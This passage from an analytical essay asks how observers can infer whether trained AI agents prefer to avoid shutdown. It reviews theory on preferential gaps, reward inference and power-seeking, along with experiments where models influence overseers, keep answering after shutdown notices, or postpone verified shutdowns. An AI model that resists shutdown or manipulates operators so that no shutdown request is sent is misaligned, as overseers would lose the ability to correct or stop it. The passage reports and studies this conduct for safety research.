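The language model's choices look more like a preferential gap than like indifference, because the test prompts amount to a small-improvement test. The amounts varied by prompt, with 30 to 50 coins for the short run and more, up to 55, for the long run. An agent indifferent between 30 coins in a short run and 31 in a long one should reliably choose 55 in a long run over 30 in a short one. The model's neutrality averaged 0.966 over the prompts, so it could have made few reliable choices of this kind. Its choices did depend on the number of coins, since it never pressed the button and then took the smaller amount.

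But the behaviour also fits a complete ordering that one could plausibly expect this training to produce. Before the multiplier is applied, the reward is the fraction of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length of the run. An agent that had learned to value this fraction would be indifferent between the best short run and the best long run, however many coins each offered. Like the agent with Armstrong's correcting term, it would have complete preferences over outcomes whose descriptions include what else was available.

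To see whether POST makes models less likely to resist shutdown, Cullen and colleagues gave the language model a further choice, with numbers like these:

- If it leaves its human overseer alone, it has a 90% chance of an early shutdown with 21 coins and a 10% chance of a late one with 46.
- If it influences the overseer, it has a 25% chance of an early shutdown with 8 coins and a 75% chance of a late one with 30.

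Influencing the overseer yields 24.5 coins on average instead of 23.5, but fewer coins at each of the two possible shutdown times. The default model chose to influence the overseer on 91% of 100 prompts, and the model trained for POST did so on 47%.

An agent that valued the fraction of available coins it collected would refuse to influence the overseer, because leaving the overseer alone scores 1 and influencing the overseer scores 0.25 × 8/21 + 0.75 × 30/46, or about 0.58. So this test can't distinguish it from an agent with a gap. A choice in which short and long runs are equally likely under both options could distinguish them. Suppose one option brings 10 coins in a short run and 50 in a long one, and the other brings 4 and 100. The agent that values fractions scores these 0.75 and 0.7 and takes the first, whereas an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ and has utility equal to coins takes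 the second, for an average of 52 coins instead of 30. Which of the two the developers have trained may not matter much for safety, since neither would give up coins to influence its shutdown in cases like these.

A rate of 47% is also hard to interpret, because a model that had only learned to answer at random would score about the same. A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports training two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and reading the probability of each answer directly. Training roughly halved Qwen's average probability of paying to influence shutdown, from 0.62 to 0.30, and lowered Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. Both ended well below one half, so they had learned more than to answer at random.

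Llama's results before this training are a problem for defining preference as choice. It gave the long run an average probability of 0.79 and had a neutrality of 0.71, so on many prompts it chose between lengths stochastically and by that definition lacked a preference. Yet on 53% of the prompts that offered a way to influence shutdown, the model's most likely answer was to do so. Cullen and colleagues had argued that the case for POST requires only that neutrality be non-trivial. Perhaps the untrained model was noisy, or its probabilities shifted with the payoffs as an indifferent agent's would. Either way, stochastic choice alone did not identify an agent that would avoid influencing its shutdown.

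Asking the models, as Dreier would ask a person, would not have helped much. The language model trained for POST gave reasons for whichever option it had picked. In one answer it said it pressed the button because this gave it access to the more valuable coin, and in another it said it left the button alone because pressing it would bring no immediate advantage. Someone who saw only one of these explanations would infer a clear preference.

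The insensitivity that identifies a gap can also make an agent collect fewer coins. Thorstad points out that a neutral agent keeps choosing at random however many more coins the longer run offers, so the loss can be arbitrarily large. In the grid with coins worth 2 and 4, a fully neutral agent averages 3 and the default agent gets 4, although both score 1 for usefulness. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their score differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. They rely on Thornley's argument that agents satisfying Neutrality+ will be useful in that sense when the length of a run is uncertain, but they have not yet tested this.

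In one set of control prompts from the later experiments, influencing shutdown brought a higher score whether shutdown came early or late, so an agent that merely lacked a preference about length should choose it. Qwen favoured it, and was close to indifferent when influencing shutdown merely did not lower the score. Llama remained reluctant to influence shutdown in both cases. Its refusals on the main test therefore fit a learned dislike of influencing shutdown at least as well as they fit a preferential gap, and an agent with that dislike can have complete preferences.

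## Which of the fitting preferences predicts what a trained agent will do

A third reply to the critics starts from the fact that many preferences fit what an agent has done so far but predict different behavior in the future, so an observer can discard those whose predictions fail. For example, Llama's refusals to influence its shutdown could come from a preferential gap or from a learned dislike, but the two explanations predict different behavior in cases where influencing shutdown leads to a better outcome no matter when the run ends.

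The deviation-count ordering does badly by this standard, because an observer has to know the agent's policy before she can write the ordering down. For the agent that left its shutdown wire alone in all 1,000 training episodes, one deviation-count ordering that fits the record predicts that it will leave the next wire alone, and another predicts that it will cut the wire.

"The agent wants facts and doesn't care about wires" is a riskier description because it predicts that the agent will cut any wire that blocks its way to an archive. A single room where the agent leaves such a wire uncut would refute it.

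### Testing a preference on new choices

The test has four steps.

1. Observe some of the agent's choices and pick a preference that fits them.
2. Fix that preference, and the list of things it ranks, before looking at any more choices.
3. Use it to predict choices in situations that played no part in the first step.
4. Compare its success with that of a rule that ascribes no preference, such as guessing at random or repeating the agent's most common past choice.

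The second step prevents an observer from rescuing a failed prediction by re-describing the outcomes. She may still revise the description, but the revised version has to pass a new test.

Fitting past choices is much easier than predicting new ones, even for ordinary shoppers. *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference* (Zadimoghaddam and Roth, 2012) reports a result by Beigman and Vohra that no method can guarantee accurate predictions from any finite number of purchases if the shopper's utility function may be anything that rises with more of each good. A shopper can therefore pass Afriat's test even though an observer can't reliably predict their next purchases.

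An observer can forecast choices once she restricts the utility function. In the simplest case that Zadimoghaddam and Roth study, each good has a fixed value per unit and a limited supply, so a buyer picks whatever gives the most value for money until the supply runs out. Suppose a research agent buys searches first when a search costs 1.5 times as much as an experiment. A search must be worth at least 1.5 experiments to the agent. If it buys experiments first when a search costs twice as much, a search is worth at most 2 experiments. The observer can predict that the agent will buy searches first at a price ratio of 1.2 and experiments first at a ratio of 3, but she can't yet predict its choice at 1.8. The number of observations she needs grows roughly with the square of the number of goods.

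This guarantee holds only if the new prices come from the same distribution as the old ones. It therefore doesn't cover the situations developers worry about most, which are unlike those in training, such as an agent's first real chance to disable its button.

### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

An observer who knew an agent's entire policy wouldn't need to know its preferences to predict its actions in that environment. She might still want to know them, because developers change their agents, for instance by giving them more time to plan. Suppose two agents never interfere with their shutdown buttons. One wants facts but doesn't foresee that a press would end its search. The other foresees this and dislikes tampering. If an upgrade lets both plan further ahead, the first may start choosing Prevent, while the second has no new reason to.

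In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) examined whether an observer can separate what an agent wants from how well it plans. Their motivating case was a machine that learns what a person wants, but their mathematics covers any deterministic policy. They define a planner as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and biases. A planner and a reward function fit a policy if the planner returns that policy when given that reward function.

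For any policy, a planner that ignores its reward function and always returns that policy is compatible with every reward function, so behaviour alone can't rule any reward function out. Armstrong and Mindermann single out three degenerate planner-reward pairs, shown here for the collector that works only on even days.

| Planner | Reward function | What the pair amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores its reward and always returns the even-day policy | 0 for everything | A habit with no goal |
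| Takes the action with the most immediate reward | 1 for each action the policy would take, 0 for others | An agent that wants to act exactly as it does |
| Takes the action with the least immediate reward | −1 for each action the policy would take, 0 for others | An agent that hates acting as it does and always does what it hates |

The first pair resembles total indifference, and the reward function in the second is the one Shah used.

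Armstrong and Mindermann prove that preferring simple explanations doesn't exclude such pairs. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it.

1. Take the simplest pair that fits the policy, whatever it is.
2. Applying its planner to its reward function yields the policy. This takes only a short extra program.
3. Another short program turns the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs.
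4. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair.

If the simplest pair takes 10,000 bits and the extra programs take 200, no degenerate pair needs more than 10,200. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function also adds almost no bits. So describing an agent as wanting facts and being good at finding them is about as simple as describing it as wanting to avoid facts and failing in exactly the way that produces the same behavior.

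These results hold for any programming language in which the extra programs are short. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that reasonable languages meet this condition, but they can't prove it, because someone could devise a language that gives the right pair a one-character name. They also conjecture that the pair most people would accept is much more complex than the degenerate ones. Their evidence is that human biases are intricate (irrelevant numbers shift what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine), that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple recipe for getting from behaviour to goals. So they have proved that simplicity favours the right pair by at most a small margin, and they have given good but informal reasons to think that it favours the wrong ones.

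The conjecture is about people, and some machines may be easier to analyze. A traditional chess program has a search routine and a separate rule for scoring positions, so the division is visible in its code. Large neural networks don't come with such a division.

Despite this result, an observer who has seen part of a policy can still expect the rest to be similar, and simplicity can guide her without reference to preferences. But she can no longer say how the agent will change when its planning improves. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that people must already share such assumptions when they judge one another's aims. Developers of a trained agent have some further evidence, because they know what they rewarded it for.

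### Counting the rewards that training allows

An observer who can't identify one reward function could reason about all those that training leaves open. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) do this in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. Their training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which the agent's actions in the states it visited during training are the best available. In the platform game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the set includes both a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

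The theorem concerns an agent that enters a new state where it can either shut down or carry on. Suppose carrying on leads to an archive where the agent can stay as long as it likes, and the agent values a reward one step later at 90% of the same reward now. A reward of 1 at every step in the archive is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10 in total. The agent collects the reward for the shutdown state only once. The next step is to swap the rewards of the two states.

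| Reward function | Reward for shutdown | Reward per step in the archive | Total value of the archive | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 3 | 30 | Shut down |
| Swapped | 3 | 50 | 500 | Stay on |

The agent never visited either state in training, so the swap doesn't affect which actions were best during training, and both functions are in the set. The swap turns a function that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on. If there are n places the agent can keep returning to, each function that favours shutdown has n swapped counterparts, and no two functions share a counterpart. So at least n/(n + 1) of the functions favour staying on, which is half when n is 1 and 90% when n is 9.

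To turn this fraction into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training is equally likely to pick any reward function in the set. They also assume that the agent learns some goal, that rewards are never negative, that the agent is patient, and that it can't get back from the new state to any state it saw in training. They call these simplifying assumptions and ask for work that relaxes them.

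The theorem also depends on how one describes states. If every state included its history, as full trajectories do, the agent could never return to a state, and there would be no swaps to count. A critic who insists on the widest domain can therefore avoid this theorem as well. But Krakovna and Kramar could reply that an agent that never treated two moments as alike couldn't have learned anything in training that applied to a new room.

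Thorstad uses much the same point to argue against them. If all training-compatible rewards were equally likely, what an agent learned in training would not affect its behavior in states it hadn't visited. Training an agent not to steal goats or garden snakes would not make it less likely to steal an albino snake, and the chance that it would walk away would fall with every extra option, such as using the snake to scare children. But actual models learn features, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases fairly reliably.

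The swap fails if the agent learns from features. Suppose its reward depends on two features, the number of facts found and whether it complied with a request to stop, and its training included many such requests. Making shutdown in the new room less attractive would require lowering the weight on compliance. Ignoring requests would then sometimes have been the best action in training, so the altered function no longer fits the training. CoinRun also supports Thorstad, because when the coin was moved, the agent's behaviour was wrong but followed a simple feature of its training levels.

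If training contained no requests to stop, however, the weight on compliance could take many values, and the observer would again have to guess. Thorstad accepts that developers may be giving models too little experience with shutdown requests. His objection defeats the estimate that nearly all agents will resist, but does not provide another.

### Measuring how much a preference predicts

Several researchers have tried to quantify how well a goal predicts behavior. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict it. For each average level of a given utility function that an agent could reach, they take the most random policy that reaches it. These policies represent agents that pursue the goal with different degrees of skill and are otherwise unpredictable.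 The score is the average log probability that the best predictor among these policies gives to the agent's actual choices, minus the log probability that a random guess would give them.

In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the policy that best predicts its behaviour gives that choice a probability of 0.8. The policy's average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A coin flip gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible with two options, and one that moves at random scores 0.

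MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. This evidence accumulates with repetition, so after 100 such choices the 80% mouse would typically have produced more than 200-million-to-one evidence that cheese affects where it goes.

The score is the same for a utility function and its opposite, so a mouse that always flees the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because systematic avoidance is no more likely to be an accident than systematic pursuit. A more serious problem for prediction is that the score doesn't limit which utility functions an observer may try. Suppose a log records each movement of the machine that twitches left and right in a fixed pattern. A utility function that rewards every log entry matching the pattern makes the pattern the only optimal policy, so the machine scores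 as high as the best mouse. The measure is useful only if the observer picks the utility function, or a limited class of them, before seeing the choices she wants to predict.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) makes this dependence explicit. It counts a variable in a causal model as an agent with a given utility function if the variable's way of responding is a best response however the rest of the system works. The paper notes that if any utility function is allowed, any variable can count as an agent, because a constant function, which describes the totally indifferent agent, makes every response a best one. Describing a variable this way yields only vacuous predictions, so none of them are false.

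Their definition of a non-trivial agent also requires the variable's way of responding to change under at least one change to the rest of the system. A deviation-count ordering built from one fixed policy fails this requirement, because the same policy is best however the environment works. But the requirement isn't sufficient, because a constant utility function also fits a variable whose way of responding changes haphazardly. The observer still has to restrict the utility functions.

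*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any such measure only indicates how well a formal model fits a system. A developer can still use such a model for forecasts, because she can check its predictions against what the agent does, as people check a weather forecast against the weather. But two developers who start from different classes of utility functions may get different scores for the same agent. The most rigorous definitions are also hard to compute for large systems in realistic settings, so Xu (2024) proposed a simpler one in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, but has tested it only in toy environments.

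An observer can often learn more from controlled changes to an agent's situation than from a single score. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B to navigate a grid to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting the grid did not significantly change its performance, as one would expect of an agent trying to reach the goal.

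They then added a key that opened nothing. An agent that cared only about the goal square would ignore it. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistakes were moves towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one contained the key, the model collected the key 67% of the time. The description "wants to reach the goal" therefore predicts most of the model's moves, and adding "is also drawn to keys" improves the prediction. The attraction to keys may be a habit from other games in which keys matter, so the second description may fail where the model doesn't treat the grid as a game.

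### Keeping running or finishing the task

In experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, a shutdown notice interrupted models partway through a list of maths problems. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems, and the three most capable models usually did.

The descriptions "the model wants to keep running" and "the model wants to finish the assigned task" both fit this result. In Thornley's terms, either kind of model prefers the unpressed lottery while it still has problems to solve. The descriptions lead to different predictions once the task is complete or the user has said that the shutdown matters more than the task.

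The follow-up experiments at Google DeepMind varied both. They used a similar environment and a stricter standard, under which the model complied only if it immediately requested the next problem, which triggered the shutdown. Even a quick attempt to save work counted as non-compliance. The rates are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, over 1,000 runs in each condition.

| Condition | Forecast if the model wants to keep running | Forecast if it wants to finish what the user assigned | Did not comply at once |
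|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown notice only | Resists | Resists | 93% |
| Advance instruction to allow a shutdown | Resists | Unclear | 16% |
| Instruction that shutdown comes before the task | Resists | Complies | 0% |
| Same, and a newer model will replace it | Resists | Complies | 0% |
| Request to shut down after the task is complete | Resists | Complies | 0% |

The last three conditions count heavily against a strong wish to keep running. The researchers had rewritten the instructions after reading Gemini's reasoning, so the new wording might have worked only on that model. To check, they gave the same instructions to OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which hadn't influenced the wording, and saw no resistance in 500 runs of each. A proposed preference should pass the same kind of test on new cases.

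These results don't rule out a weak preference to keep running, since a clear instruction might outweigh it. They also don't cover every model. In the original study, Grok 4 usually resisted even when told to put shutdown before the current task. An agent that wanted only to carry out its user's instructions would have complied. Grok 4's behaviour fits better with a drive to complete tasks that is partly independent of instructions, although the strongest wording nearly eliminated its resistance. The DeepMind researchers didn't test Grok 4, so their study doesn't show whether it would shut down willingly after finishing its task.

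Gemini's reasoning suggested another explanation based on its beliefs. It wondered whether the shutdown was part of the puzzle in a third of the runs where it failed to comply with the bare notice, and in 89% of the much smaller number of failures with the advance instruction. A model that thinks this might behave quite differently when it believes the shutdown is real.

Researchers disagree about how reassuring the task-based explanation is. Some point out that theorists predicted agents would resist shutdown as a means to completing a task, and that an agent could work this out afresh for every new task without any lasting wish to survive. Others reply that if the goal comes from the user's instructions, those instructions can also include a rule that overrides it, whereas an instruction may not override a goal that the agent acquired in training. Both sides accept the same description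 of the agent in these experiments, but they disagree about how far it extends to agents with long tasks and goals of their own, which the experiments did not include.

Newer tests use more realistic work. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), which Thornley co-authored, cites Krakovna and Kramar's theorem as one reason to expect resistance to shutdown, then measures how often it occurs. The researchers inserted a shutdown request into recorded coding sessions and asked a model to respond. They ran 63,000 trials with seven models, using two programming benchmarks and conversations from real developers. The models could check a signature to verify whether the request came from their trusted operator. The models failed to comply most often on Terminal-Bench 2, in 3.6% of trials. The rate was 1.4% in the developer conversations and 0.8% on the other benchmark, SWE-bench Verified.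 The highest rate for any model was 11.7%.

They also ran the benchmarks without a trusted operator or a signature check, and separately hid unauthorized shutdown requests in files that the models read during their tasks. These are the results on Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Non-compliance, signature check available | Non-compliance, no signature check | Stopped for a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
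| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

Fable 5's rate of noncompliance fell from 23% to zero when it could check a signature to verify the request. Distrust of unverified requests predicts that fall, and it also predicts that Qwen and Fable 5 would ignore the hidden requests. A preference to keep running could explain the runs without a signature check, but it wouldn't make a model more cooperative on learning that the request was genuine. The comparison isn't clean, because the version with the signature check also gave the models an explicit way to stop and reminded them about the check.

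Distrust doesn't explain all of the non-compliance, since some models kept working after the signature check confirmed the request. In developer conversations, 61% of non-compliant responses came after a successful check. Kimi, for example, verified one request and then postponed its shutdown because it had a finished fix to submit.

The task-based explanation also predicts that a model will resist less if someone cancels its task, because it no longer has that reason to continue. Cancellation wouldn't affect a preference for staying running. Biyani and colleagues found the lowest non-compliance for cancelled tasks in all three settings. In the developer conversations, the rate was 0.3%, against 2.7% for a plain request to stop. But an emergency halt ordered by an overseer, with no mention of cancellation, produced a rate of only 0.4% there, so part of the difference may come from wording.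 One might also expect more resistance as a task nears completion. Resistance did increase towards the end of sessions on SWE-bench Verified, but on Terminal-Bench 2 it was highest in the middle, and in the developer conversations it showed no clear trend.

Biyani and colleagues note that they tested only goals given to the models in context, not goals acquired during training. Their tests also begin when a request arrives, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending one would score as fully compliant. An observer who had learned to predict these trials very well would still be extrapolating if she forecast behavior in either case.

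### Evidence from inside the network

Mentalists think preferences are internal states, so they would expect some of these questions to have answers inside the network. Arghal and colleagues give two reasons for looking there. A model that fails to pursue a goal may have the goal but lack the ability, and a model with a harmful goal may behave well while doing so serves that goal. An observer can't tell these possibilities apart using only the behaviour seen so far.

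After testing the behaviour of GPT-OSS-20B, they trained probes, small models that try to read specific information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered plans several moves ahead and a coarse map of the grid showing roughly where the agent and the goal were. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. Its internal activity contained more information about the layout and longer plans before it reasoned in words, and more about the next move afterwards.

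Such findings help separate the planner from the reward. If the model walks away from the goal and a probe shows that its map has the goal in the wrong place, the fault is probably in its beliefs rather than its preferences. A developer could use the same method on an agent that leaves its shutdown button alone. If its network represented the button and correctly predicted that a press would end the run, she could rule out ignorance as the explanation.

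This method cannot yet settle a dispute about preferences. A probe can show that a network contains some information, but the network may not use it. Researchers can check by altering the internal activity and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Earlier work on a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello found a representation of the board that does influence its moves. But that representation is a belief, and a network's preferences may not have a separate location. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* points out that it is also hard to say where a goal begins and ends in accounts based on a network's mechanisms. An observer would still have to decide which internal patterns count as a preference for staying on, and then check that choice against new behaviour.

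Training a probe also requires examples with known answers. Arghal and colleagues could compare what they decoded with the actual grid because they had drawn it and knew where the goal was. Training a probe for whether a model wants to keep running would require a set of models for which the answer is already known, and nobody has one.
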